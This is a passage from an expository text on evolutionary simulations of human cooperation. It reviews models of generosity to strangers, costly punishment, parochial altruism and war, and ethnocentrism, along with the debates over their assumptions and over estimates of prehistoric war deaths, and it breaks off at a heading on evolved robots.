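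A finding that a strategy is unstable still holds when more strategies are added to the game, as long as the payoffs stay the same. In the 1973 model, Hawk is unstable because Mouse does better in a population of Hawks. Adding a hundred strategies would not change that, since a rare Mouse would still meet almost only Hawks and would still earn 19.5 to their −19.5. A finding that a strategy is stable is less secure, because a strategy not yet considered could displace it. An evolutionary psychologist who cites a game to show that selection would have produced reciprocity, restraint or a taste for punishing cheats is relying on a finding of stability, and also needs evidence that ancestral humans had roughly those options and payoffs.

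## A test by evolutionary psychologists: why people are generous to strangers

In 2011 Cosmides and Tooby, working with Andrew Delton and Max Krasnow, used a simulated population to defend an explanation from their own field. They found that selection for reciprocity could also make people generous to strangers they will never meet again. Critics answered that the result came from the short list of strategies available to the agents. One critic reran the same simulation with a few more strategies, which makes it easy to find the assumption that divides the two sides.

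### Giving without a return

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money to divide with an anonymous stranger, who has no say in the division. The player earns most by keeping everything, yet many players give away a substantial share. People also often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they know they will play only once. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive*, give the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a place she never plans to visit again. The waiter is not a relative and will have no chance to return the favour, and nobody she knows is watching. Hamilton's rule, reciprocity and reputation therefore all seem to predict that she will keep her money.

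Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review the two main explanations and find problems with both. According to the first, generosity to strangers is a by-product of reciprocity. On this view, human social psychology evolved in small groups where people nearly always met again, so people are generous in laboratory experiments even to strangers they won't meet again. But hunter-gatherers probably did meet strangers, for example when trading or feuding. People today are also good at noticing whether kindness is likely to be repaid. They cooperate more when others can see them and less when a relationship is about to end.

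The second explanation, cultural group selection, is that groups with cooperative customs outcompeted other groups, and people evolved to learn their own group's customs and to help its members, even in a one-shot interaction. This predicts generosity only towards fellow members, but a player in an anonymous experiment has no particular reason to think that their partner belongs to the same group. Raihani and Bshary add that levels of cooperation seem to vary about as much within cultures as between them, which weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for cultural group selection.

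### The cheaper mistake

In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) defended a version of the by-product explanation that allows for ancestral strangers. They reasoned that nobody can be certain an encounter is one-shot while both people are alive. In a small population that travelled on foot, meeting someone once was a sign that the two might meet again. Helping someone who never returns wastes one favour, but cheating someone who does return may lose years of mutual help. If the second mistake does much more harm, selection should favour people who often make the first.

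A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 3, and that the partner plays tit-for-tat. If the two never meet again, an agent that cooperates ends up 1 worse off than an agent that defects. If they play *n* rounds, a cooperator earns 2 per round, or 2*n* altogether. A constant defector earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops helping. Let *b* be the benefit, *c* the cost and *p* the chance that the interaction is a repeated one. The average gain from cooperating rather than defecting is then

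*p*[*n*(*b* − *c*) − *b*] − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If an agent is 84% sure it will never see its partner again, *p* is 0.16. When a repeated interaction lasts ten rounds, the expected gain from cooperating is 0.16 × 17 − 0.84, or 1.88. With five rounds it is 0.28, and with three it is −0.36. At ten rounds, cooperating is the better choice whenever the chance of a repeated interaction is above about 5.6%. In the five- and ten-round cases, then, an agent that defects because it will probably never see its partner again does worse than one that cooperates anyway.

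### Five hundred agents and an unreliable cue

Delton and colleagues simulated 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation the program paired the agents at random and assigned each pair to a one-shot or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then saw a cue, a number that stood for everything that might suggest the pair would meet again, such as the partner's accent or the distance from home. The program drew the cue from one of two overlapping bell curves, with higher values on average for repeated pairs. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and those that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and 5% of offspring had a slightly altered gene.

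In one set of simulations, the agents' beliefs were as accurate as the cue allowed. Each agent used Bayes' rule to combine the cue with the true share of one-shot pairs, and believed whichever kind of interaction was more probable. The chance of cooperating given each belief could evolve. The first generation almost always defected when it believed an interaction was one-shot and almost always cooperated when it believed the interaction was repeated. If that was the best policy, it should have persisted in later generations.

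In the main example, an agent that helped lost 1 and its partner gained 3, half the pairs were one-shot, and the centres of the two curves were two standard deviations apart. An agent that believed its interaction was one-shot was wrong 16% of the time. Agents with that belief still evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated interactions averaged 5 rounds, and 96% of the time when they averaged 10. With the curves three standard deviations apart, the belief was wrong only 7% of the time, but agents that held it still evolved to cooperate 47% of the time when repeated interactions averaged 10 rounds. For *p* = 0.07 and *n* = 10, the formula above gives a gain of only 0.26, which may be why cooperation stayed well below 100%.

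In the other set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the beliefs could become biased. Each agent inherited a threshold and judged an interaction to be repeated if the cue was above that threshold. The first generation's threshold made both mistakes equally common, at about 16% each in the main example. Selection lowered the threshold until agents cooperated in about 60% of one-shot interactions and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

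Each set covered 750 combinations of benefit, interaction length, cue quality and share of one-shot pairs, with four runs of each. In the first set, the chance that a repeated interaction would continue for another round accounted for about a third of the variation in one-shot cooperation, while cue quality accounted for about 1%. Generosity failed to evolve mainly where repeated interactions were short and the benefit was small, conditions in which reciprocity also has trouble evolving. Delton and colleagues then repeated the simulations with a 5% chance that an agent would defect by accident. To maximize the damage from accidents, they also replaced tit-for-tat with a harsher strategy that never cooperates again after one defection. Generosity still evolved, and fell substantially only when 90% of pairs were one-shot.

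The two sets of simulations correspond to different psychologies. A participant might fully believe that she will never meet her partner and give anyway, or she might say she believes it while part of her mind remains unconvinced. Delton and colleagues think selection has probably affected both motives and beliefs, and they left the question open. They cite evidence that people respond to more than what an experimenter tells them. Verbal promises of anonymity often fail to make players more selfish, but a procedure that visibly guarantees anonymity reduces giving. A person who had learned a norm of sharing might react in the same way, so this evidence does not show which of the rival explanations is right.

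The modellers also built several assumptions into the simulation. Agents in the first generation already practised reciprocity, cooperating when they expected to meet a partner again. Delton and colleagues thought that even the lowest share of one-shot pairs they tried, 10%, was probably ten times too high for ancestral hunter-gatherers, but they had no count of such meetings. The most consequential assumption was that agents could behave in only two ways. An agent that defected on the first move had to defect for the rest of the interaction.

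### What if a bad start can be repaired?

McNally and Tanner raised this last point in a letter published the same year. People can start out wary and cooperate later, and they can forgive a partner who starts out that way. McNally and Tanner argued that generosity towards one-shot partners might be much less common if the simulation included hesitant or forgiving strategies.

The earlier calculation shows why. Imagine an agent that defects on the first move and cooperates from then on. Against tit-for-tat it earns 3 in the first round and loses 1 in the second, when its partner retaliates. From the third round on, both cooperate. After two rounds it has 2 points where a steady cooperator would have 4. Its bad start has cost it 2 points, the value of one round of mutual cooperation, however long the relationship lasts. The average gain from cooperating on the first move is now

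*p*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which comes to −0.52 for the same agent with *p* = 0.16. If the partner plays tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, a single defection costs nothing and saves the price of one favour. The table gives the average gain from cooperating on the first move in each case, with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.16.

| Rounds in a repeated interaction | First defection ends cooperation | First defection costs one round of cooperation | Partner overlooks the first defection |
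|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.36 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.28 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1.88 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 30.68 | −0.52 | −1.00 |

At these values, adding one strategy reverses the result for any relationship of five rounds or more, though larger benefits can restore it. When the alternative is a hesitant start against tit-for-tat, cooperating first is the better choice if *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, which means a chance above one third when the benefit is 3 but only above one tenth when it is 10. An agent with a 16% chance of meeting its partner again should therefore still be generous when the benefit is 10. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the relationship, which was central to the original argument.

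Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, conceded that hesitant strategies would shrink the advantage of cooperating first, but insisted that selection would still favor it. That is true only for some values of *p*, *b* and *c*, as the change from 1.88 to −0.52 shows. They also argued that a hesitant strategy could not represent people, because people are generous on the first move. But the simulation was supposed to explain that generosity, so it is a poor reason for excluding a competing strategy. García and Traulsen pointed out, about strategy sets in general, that a strategy nobody observes can still affect which others survive.

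### Zefferman reruns the simulation

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested the objection by rebuilding the threshold version, with its creators' help on unclear details, and running it with the same 750 combinations of parameters. He also ran a version in which each agent had ten partners in its lifetime instead of one, because in the original a pair that happened to play hundreds of rounds could leave a huge number of offspring through luck alone.

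Zefferman reproduced the original result when he used the same two strategies. When he replaced constant defection with the hesitant strategy, one-shot cooperation became less common. In a further simulation, he used a more guarded hesitant strategy, in which agents defected first, cooperated second, and then kept cooperating until their partner defected. He also gave 5% of the initial population tit-for-two-tats in place of tit-for-tat. One-shot cooperation fell sharply under every combination of parameters and in most cases almost vanished. Agents evolved to defect on the first move even when the cue strongly suggested that they would meet again.

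Zefferman checked this with algebra for agents that get no cue, using the 250 combinations of Delton and colleagues' values for benefit, interaction length and share of one-shot pairs. Cooperating on the first move is stable in 64% of the combinations when tit-for-tat competes only with the simple hesitant strategy, but in none when the alternatives are tit-for-two-tats and the guarded strategy.

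Zefferman concluded from this that ancestral groups would have settled into different habits, since repeated games have many possible outcomes, and that a person would have done best by learning whatever the local group did. Cooperative groups could then have outcompeted the rest. This is the cultural explanation again, but his simulations support it only indirectly. They contain no agents that learn norms and no competing groups. Outcomes differed because he changed the list of strategies between simulations, and treating those lists as the histories of different societies is an additional assumption.

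Zefferman's article appeared in a journal in 2014, with four simulations instead of three. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied in *An independent replication*. They counted the first two simulations as confirmation and said that their own model also predicted the other two. In those two, the best opening move is to defect even if a long relationship is certain, so an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a one-shot meeting. The argument about harmful mistakes applies only when defecting first in a long relationship is worse than cooperating.

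That is a fair account of the arithmetic, as the last column of the table shows, but Delton and Krasnow conceded more than they acknowledged. They wrote that when cooperation does not evolve in long interactions, it does not evolve in one-shot interactions either. But two of Zefferman's guarded agents cooperate with each other from the second round until the relationship ends. Reciprocity does well in such a population, and only the generous first move has disappeared. In 2011 Delton and colleagues had concluded that one-shot generosity should commonly evolve alongside reciprocity. That follows only if the reciprocity is also of a kind that punishes a bad start heavily.

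Delton and Krasnow illustrated their argument with a story about a traveller at an airport who declines to share a taxi with a man in khakis. The next day the man turns out to be the head of the department where she has a job interview, and her refusal to share the taxi loses her the job. The story depends on the man not forgiving her. If he had accepted an apology, she would have had little reason to share taxis with strangers in future. Raihani and Bshary also attribute the 2011 result to unforgiving behaviour, which they ascribe to tit-for-tat. But tit-for-tat would resume cooperating as soon as its partner did. Cooperation never resumes because defectors in the program can never change their behaviour.

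How forgiving ancestral people were and how easily they could find other partners are questions about real societies. Raihani and Bshary suggest that helping strangers may be a way of finding good partners. If a slighted partner can leave, a bad first impression becomes damaging again, but neither side simulated agents that could leave.

Delton and Krasnow concluded that the two papers addressed different questions. They had assumed that reciprocity existed, as leading supporters of cultural selection also do, and asked what uncertainty would add, whereas in their view Zefferman wanted an explanation of cooperation in general. They considered the evidence for psychological adaptations for reciprocity overwhelming, but accepted that nobody could establish or refute such adaptations with "his – or our – simple models" alone. They said that a challenge would need a detailed look at ethnographic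 and psychological evidence. The 2011 result shows only that selection for reciprocity can produce generosity towards one-shot partners if a bad start is harmful enough, and nobody has shown that a bad start was that harmful for human ancestors.

### Punishing a little

Krasnow and Delton's team also studied a related puzzle, in which changing the set of strategies supported their case. People sometimes punish those who do not contribute to a shared effort, even at a loss to themselves. Someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefits without that loss, so punishers should die out, and free riders should then take over. Many researchers had concluded that only competition between groups could prevent this.

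In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) objected that earlier modellers had divided agents into types, so that a punisher had to punish every free rider every time. This is wasteful in a large group, because many agents take a loss to punish a free rider when punishment by one could have been enough to make it contribute. Agents in their own model inherited a probability of punishing, which could evolve to any value from 0 to 1. A separate gene set the probability of contributing. Both probabilities began near 0.1.

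Groups had between 5 and 25 members. In each round, an agent could contribute 1 unit to give every member, itself included, a benefit of between 0.2 and 1 unit. It could then give up 1 unit to take 0.9 from a free rider. Agents remembered who had punished them and always contributed when any of those individuals was in their group. They learned nothing from seeing others punished, so each punisher had to build its own reputation with each free rider. In half the simulations, groups stayed together for life, and in the rest, agents joined a new group every round. Offspring scattered at random across the population, which ruled out selection between groups.

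In one run, groups had five members, the benefit was 0.8, and two agents could expect to meet about 50 times. The probability of punishing rose to about 0.2, which gave a free rider a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of the other four members. The probability of contributing without pressure from a known punisher rose to about 0.9.

The payoffs in this run help explain the result. An agent that doesn't contribute keeps 1 and loses its own 0.8 share of the benefit, a net gain of 0.2, but it can expect to lose 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 through punishment. The punisher loses 1 by punishing, but an agent that used to contribute 90% of the time then always contributes in the punisher's presence. This gives the punisher an extra 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 at each meeting, or about 4 over 50 meetings. The gain is smaller if another group member has already punished the same agent, but it can still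 easily exceed the 1 lost.

Larger groups needed even less punishment from each member. With 20 members and the same benefit, agents punished only about 10% of the free riders they met, and at least 90% of agents contributed. At that rate, the 19 other members together spent an average of 1.9 points punishing a single free rider, compared with 19 points if all of them had punished.

As a control, Krasnow and colleagues reran every simulation with agents that could not remember who had punished them, so punishment could no longer persuade free riders to contribute. The average probability of punishing fell from 7.9% to 1.4%, so the benefit of recruiting contributors mattered. They ran no matching control with all-or-nothing punishers, so it is unknown how much letting punitiveness vary by degree mattered within their simulation. Krasnow and Delton later wrote that this variation solved the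 problem, but they based this on a comparison with older models that also differed in other ways.

Krasnow and colleagues also did not let their agents punish contributors, whereas Rand and Nowak did. Krasnow and colleagues acknowledged that such punishment can change the outcome, but left it for later work. Allowing it would be a natural test of their explanation, especially since they criticised earlier modellers for restricting what punishers could do.

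### Reciprocity with finer gradations

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) returned to the original dispute in *Super-additive cooperation*, where they allowed cooperation to vary by degree. Two players each receive an endowment. The first can transfer any part of it to the second, who can then transfer any amount back, and the experimenters double every transfer. Each agent inherits the size of its first transfer and a rule for responding to its partner's latest transfer.

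In the simplest version of the model, an agent could always return more than it had received, always return less, or return the same amount. Repeated interactions sustained cooperation under a wide range of conditions. Efferson and colleagues next allowed a slightly more flexible rule they called ambiguous reciprocity, under which an agent could be more generous than a stingy partner and less generous than a kind one. Cooperative strategies still spread in many simulations, but they never lasted. Extending the relationship from 100 interactions to 1,000 made little or no difference.

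The collapse happened in stages. Once nearly all agents were transferring close to the maximum, it hardly mattered whether an agent's rule was to raise its partner's offer by a little or a lot, so those rules drifted, much as unconditional cooperators drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. Some of the rules allowed ambiguous reciprocators to spread, and these then gave way to agents that always returned less than they received. Ambiguous reciprocators caused the collapse but were rare by the end, so a modeller who included only the strategies that people commonly use would have missed them.

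Efferson and colleagues argue that repeated interactions cannot explain cooperation between one-shot partners because they do not reliably produce cooperation between long-term partners either. This is a more serious problem for the 2011 explanation than Zefferman's hesitant agents, because Delton and Krasnow had assumed reciprocity and asked what followed from it. The model used by Efferson and colleagues is also limited because its agents cannot choose their partners and respond only to the latest transfer.

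Competition between groups, the rival explanation, also failed to sustain cooperation by itself except under a narrow set of conditions. Together, the two mechanisms often sustained cooperation where each had failed alone, producing agents that were generous to members of their own group and much less so to outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea played the game once.

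## Simulated groups, war and favouritism towards one's own group

Darwin suggested that tribes whose members were brave and loyal to one another would defeat tribes whose members were not, which might explain the favouritism that Efferson and colleagues found. But this explains generosity only if tribes fought often, and it is hard to explain why they would, because someone who starts a fight with the neighbours may be killed and loses trading partners. Of two influential simulations, the one from 2007 includes wars between groups, while in the one from 2006 nobody fights and agents only choose whom to help.

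### Altruists who fight

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked whether generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards other groups could evolve together when neither would evolve alone. Their agents carry two genes. One makes an agent an altruist or a non-altruist, and the other makes it parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant.

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
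|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Pays into a common pool, provokes hostility and fights | Pays into the pool and gains from peaceful contact |
| Non-altruist | Provokes hostility but does not fight | Pays nothing and gains from peaceful contact |

The population consists of 20 groups of 26 agents. With children and old people included, each group would number about 78, or roughly three foraging bands. An altruist contributes 0.01 to a pool, and this amount is doubled and divided among all 26 members, so the altruist has a net loss of about 0.009. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant agent gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, and parochial agents gain nothing. Selection within a group therefore works against both altruism and parochialism.

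In every generation, each group meets another. The more parochial agents either group has, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Choi and Bowles chose this rule because evenly matched groups of humans and other primates tend to avoid costly fights.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other are parochial altruists and everyone else is tolerant. A meeting between them turns hostile 76% of the time, and one in five hostile meetings leads to war, so the chance of war is about 15%. A war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. The group with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children replace the dead.

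Agents then mate at random within their group, and couples with higher payoffs have more children. Each child has a 25% chance of moving to another group and a 0.5% chance of receiving a random type. Because children inherit the two genes separately, a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist are equally likely to have a child of any of the four types. Choi and Bowles did not want to build in the association between altruism and parochialism that they hoped to explain.

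The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of agents are parochial altruists and 24% of meetings are hostile. In the warlike state, about two thirds of agents are parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings are hostile. Chance events occasionally push the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40% to 70% of the population, since groups are then most unequal. Wars are less frequent when nearly everyone is a parochial altruist because, although hostility is common, few groups can expect an easy victory.

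Smaller groups and less migration favour the warlike state, because both preserve chance differences between groups. Killing more of the losing side's civilians also favours it. As mortality among fighters rises, the share of deaths due to war first increases and then falls, because too few parochial altruists survive to start wars. Plausible changes to the cost and benefit of the common pool make little difference.

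### Why the fighters spread

A parochial altruist would leave more offspring if it switched to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that its group would lose. The type still spreads because groups with many fighters win, and the winners' children settle the losers' land. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, a mathematical treatment of the same problem, shows that selection for fighting is stronger when victors repopulate a defeated group's territory than when they only take its resources and grow for a while.

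Choi and Bowles also held group size constant except after a war, so a generous group could not outgrow its neighbours in peacetime. They point out that this makes it harder for altruism to evolve. It also leaves war as the only way for altruism to succeed, so the simulation cannot test whether altruism could evolve peacefully.

Another assumption, which has received less attention, is that a single gene determines both whether an agent shares with its group and whether it is willing to die for it. When war favours fighters, sharing spreads too, because every fighter shares. If the two behaviours had separate genes, an agent could fight without sharing its food, and it is unclear how much sharing would remain.

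Warlikeness might evolve among agents with no altruism. Tooby and Cosmides argued that selection could favour joining an attack even when the chance of death is high, provided that the attackers share the risks and the spoils equally. The essay *War. What is it good for?* notes that they gave no mathematical model, but a hypothetical example illustrates the argument. Ten men would have two children each if they stayed at home. Instead they raid a neighbouring group, three of them die at random, and the seven survivors gain enough mates and land to raise thirty children between them. Each man could therefore expect three children when he set out, one more than if he had stayed at home.

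Choi and Bowles's agents also either give or withhold, and cannot adjust to what their companions do. In Zhang and Perc's *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (2016), 400 agents in groups of 20 each followed one of 27 rules for changing their contribution in response to the group's average. These groups also came into conflict, but the agents had no gene for hostility. Contributions fell from 50% to below 10% in the first 20 generations, then rose to about 80%. By then about 90% of agents followed one cautious rule, giving nothing while the group's average was low and everything once everyone else gave everything. When agents could make only fixed contributions, cooperation did not evolve unless selection within groups was weak.

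As in the earlier model, more frequent conflict, smaller groups and less migration increased cooperation, so these effects appear robust. However, the kind of cooperator that evolved differed between the two models. Conflict between groups can favour agents who insist that others contribute too, and their psychology is closer to reciprocity than to self-sacrifice.

### Favouring one's own colour

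Axelrod published the earlier simulation with Ross Hammond, another political scientist, in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006). Each agent has one of four visible colours and two genes. One gene determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and the other whether it helps neighbours of other colours.

| Strategy | Own colour | Other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses |
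| Humanitarian | Helps | Helps |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps |

The agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, which starts empty. In each period a newcomer with random traits arrives in a random cell. Every agent starts the period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by one percentage point and raises the neighbour's by three. An agent that reproduces puts its offspring in an empty cell next to its own, and each inherited trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

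Hammond and Axelrod ran the program ten times for 2,000 periods each. Over the last 100 periods, 76% of agents were ethnocentric, compared with the 25% expected if selection had favoured none of the four strategies. The agents have no memory and cannot recognise individuals, so favouritism of this kind needs very little intelligence.

The result depends on offspring staying near their parents, which makes a neighbour of the same colour likely to be a relative and to carry the same gene for helping. Helping has a cost of one and a benefit of three, so under Hamilton's rule it spreads when relatedness is above one third, though competition for empty cells makes this a rough guide. If the program gave each newborn a random colour, colour would be unrelated to kinship, and an ethnocentric agent would help a random quarter of its neighbours. The simulation is therefore a model of kin altruism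 in which colour is the cue to kinship.

This explains why agents help their own colour, but not why humanitarians do worse than ethnocentric agents, since humanitarians help their relatives too. *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, by Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, examines that question. While the grid is mostly empty, agents live in small colonies of relatives and the two strategies behave almost identically. Once colonies of different colours meet, an ethnocentric agent at the border gains three points from a humanitarian neighbour and gives nothing back, while the humanitarian loses one. Stopping a simulation early would therefore make humanitarians look more successful than they are in the long run.

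Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouring one's own group could sustain cooperation among agents who would otherwise defect. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* challenges this by showing that agents cooperated more when the colours marking their groups were removed from the model. Agents that cannot see colours cannot refuse to cooperate with neighbours of a different colour, and their neighbours are still mostly relatives, so local reproduction was evidently enough to sustain cooperation. The article also shows that Hammond and Axelrod's results are sensitive to their assumptions about geography.

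In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) let agents move around and found that ethnocentrism also declined as mobility rose. One would expect this if colour matters only as a sign of kinship, since agents that move away leave their relatives behind.

Hales and Edmonds (2018), in *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism*, simulated agents that had a fixed ethnicity but could, within a single lifetime, join or leave cultural groups and change whom they counted as one of their own. The agents came to rely mostly on the changeable cultural markers, which allowed cooperation across ethnic lines, with occasional bouts of ethnocentrism.

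To apply the original result to human ancestors, an evolutionary psychologist would need evidence that foragers regularly met people who looked or sounded different, and that those differences reliably reflected descent. Even then, the result would not support the idea that humans evolved to make war, because Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentric agents only refuse to help outsiders and never attack them.

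### Putting a number on prehistoric war

Choi and Bowles chose group sizes and migration rates to resemble those of foragers before about 7,000 years ago. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, went further and used evidence of real deaths to calculate how costly altruism could have been and still have spread. His formula is

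*C* = 2*ka*[*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*].

Here *C* is the largest loss of offspring that altruism can cause the altruist, as a fraction of an average person's offspring. *k* is the chance that a group fights a decisive war in a given generation, and *a* measures how much a larger share of altruists improves its chance of winning. *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and *n* is the number of people in one generation of a group. The 2 appears because the winners fill two territories, and 1/*n* is the altruist's own share of the group's better prospects.

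Bowles describes this condition as a counterpart to Hamilton's rule, with *F* as the measure of relatedness. Biologists still argue about whether to call a process like this group selection or kin selection, but the quantities to measure are the same either way.

To find *k*, Bowles collected 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of deaths due to war, and these estimates averaged 14%. He treated the deaths as if they had all occurred in wars that wiped out the losing group. An average group loses half its wars, so *k* must be twice the share of deaths, or 0.28, which is one such war every three or four generations.

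For three neighbouring peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Bowles could combine death rates with genetic data from the same region (*F* = 0.04). He again used groups of 26 and set *a* to 2.

| People | Share of deaths due to war | Highest cost altruism could have |
|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 0.133 |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 0.064 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 |

These costs are large. Without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations. The three limits fall by about half in very large groups, where the altruist's own share of the benefit disappears.

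The value of *a* affects the result as strongly as the number of deaths, and Bowles says there is no way to estimate *a* for hunter-gatherers. Setting *a* to 2 means that when two groups differ by ten percentage points in their share of altruists, the more altruistic group wins 60% of the time. If that group won only 55% of the time, every limit in the table would be half as large.

The number of war deaths matters less for bravery than for other kinds of altruism. Bowles considers a warrior who has a 20% chance of dying in any war that his group wins, while his less brave companions survive. In a lost war, everyone dies. The warrior's average loss of fitness from being brave is 0.2 times the share of deaths due to war, or 0.028 when that share is 14%. With the Arnhem Land figures, altruism can spread if the loss is below about 0.64 times the same share. The warrior's loss is below this limit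 however rare war is, although rarer wars make selection slower and easier for chance to overwhelm. People who share food give something up every day, in peace as well as war, so a lower estimate of war deaths threatens the claim that war made people generous.

### Which deaths count?

Bowles's estimates of the share of deaths due to war range from zero at a site in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia, while another cemetery nearby in Nubia gives 3%. Ten of the fifteen archaeological estimates come from the last 10,000 years, after the Pleistocene had ended. Bowles warns that archaeologists may prefer to study and publish violent burials, and that they cannot always tell a war death from a killing within the group. On the other hand, many weapons leave no mark on a skeleton. US Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds in the nineteenth century found that fewer than a third of the arrows had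 struck bone.

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, examined every killing that early ethnographers had reported for 21 mobile forager societies. They counted 148 lethal events, 69 of them among the Tiwi. Where the details were clear, 55% involved one killer and one victim. Many killings arose from insults, revenge or quarrels over a particular woman, and very few from disputes over resources. In about half the societies, no killing involved more than one attacker. Disputes between groups accounted for about a third of the events, but three quarters of those were among the Tiwi. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides, with some feuds and a minority of wars, and that this contradicted Bowles's picture of widespread warfare.

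In his reply, *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles objected that Fry and Söderberg had measured the wrong quantity. His formula requires the share of all deaths caused by conflict between groups, but they had counted the share of killings that were warlike. Among the Tiwi, for example, more than half of recorded killings arose from disputes between groups, yet Bowles estimates that war caused only 10% of all deaths, which is below his average. Removing the Tiwi from his data as a supposedly exceptional case would therefore raise the average. Fry and Söderberg had also objected to estimates that included deaths in fights with people who were not hunter-gatherers. Only two of the 23 estimates did so, and without them the average falls from 14% to 13%.

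Bowles also argued that Fry and Söderberg's sample made the past look too peaceful. It leaves out settled foragers, who often fought more, and every society in it lived under the formal authority of a state that tried to suppress fighting. The climate was also far more stable in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than in the late Pleistocene, when droughts and migrations would have forced strangers together. He noted that Fry and Söderberg had missed at least four killings between tribes in the Andaman Islands that are reported in an ethnography they cite.

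These are good answers to the charge of miscounting, but Fry and Söderberg's cases raise another difficulty. Bowles argues that motives are irrelevant to evolution, and that a revenge killing counts if several members of one group cooperate to kill a member of another. His formula then converts such deaths into an equivalent number of conquests, in which the winners' children replace the losers. But after an ordinary revenge killing, the victim's own group may raise the next generation on the same land, and the killers' group gains little. Such a death belongs in a count of violence but contributes almost nothing to selection between groups. In defence of his method, Bowles points out that defeated survivors may lose territory and have fewer children, which a count of deaths misses. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how often ancestral groups displaced one another, which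 deaths indicate only indirectly.

Archaeologists and anthropologists still disagree about how old war is. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) describes one side that traces war back to the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and another that considers it a recent innovation.

### Are generous people also warlike?

The simulations show that generosity and hostility to outsiders could evolve together if fighters win wars, winners replace losers and willingness to fight goes with willingness to share. Choi and Bowles claimed no more than this about human genes, and wrote that there was no evidence that the genes in their model exist. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible because of the assumptions needed to fit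 the model to prehistory.

Böhm and colleagues tested whether the model describes the preferences of living people, which might change through experience or culture. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, which measured generosity. They then divided money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing for themselves, which measured favouritism. Across five studies and 2,156 observations, the most common combination, at 43%, was generous and even-handed. A further 29% were selfish and favoured their own group. Only 14% were generous and favoured their own group, and 8% were selfish and even-handed.

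In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the common types are parochial altruists and tolerant non-altruists. Most of Böhm and colleagues' participants behaved as tolerant altruists or parochial non-altruists, the two types that are rare in the simulation. Dividing small sums is very different from going to war, and most participants were German or American, but the result counts against the view that generosity and hostility go together.

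One of the studies was of the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples. Those living near a hostile border were more generous to other Nyangatom than those living in the interior, as the model predicts. They did not favour their own people more strongly, but participants varied little on this measure, with 100 of the 111 in the same category of mild favouritism. In a study of 236 Americans, participants showed more favouritism when they thought the conflict between two groups was intense, but they were no more generous. The same person's favouritism also varied depending on who the outsiders were, which a model with one gene for hostility to all outsiders cannot represent. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* (2020) reviews other field and laboratory work and also reports mixed evidence that the two traits occur together.

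Bowles thinks his argument applies even more strongly to customs than to genes, because neighbouring groups differ more in culture than in ancestry. If he is right, war could have spread customs of sharing and fighting without changing inherited psychology, and the model would support a rival to the explanation from evolutionary psychology.

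## Kin altruism in evolved robots and digital organisms

Choi and Bowles's agents had a gene for altruism, and Hammond and Axelrod's had a gene for helping neighbours of the same colour. Real genes rarely affect behaviour so simply. A mutation that makes an animal more helpful may also change how it moves or feeds, and its effect may depend on the animal's other genes. Hamilton's original derivation of his rule, that helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, assumed small genetic effects that add up. Two teams have studied kin altruism in populations where genes affect helping less directly, one by evolving the neural networks of simulated robots and the other by evolving computer programs that copy themselves.

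### Robots that share food

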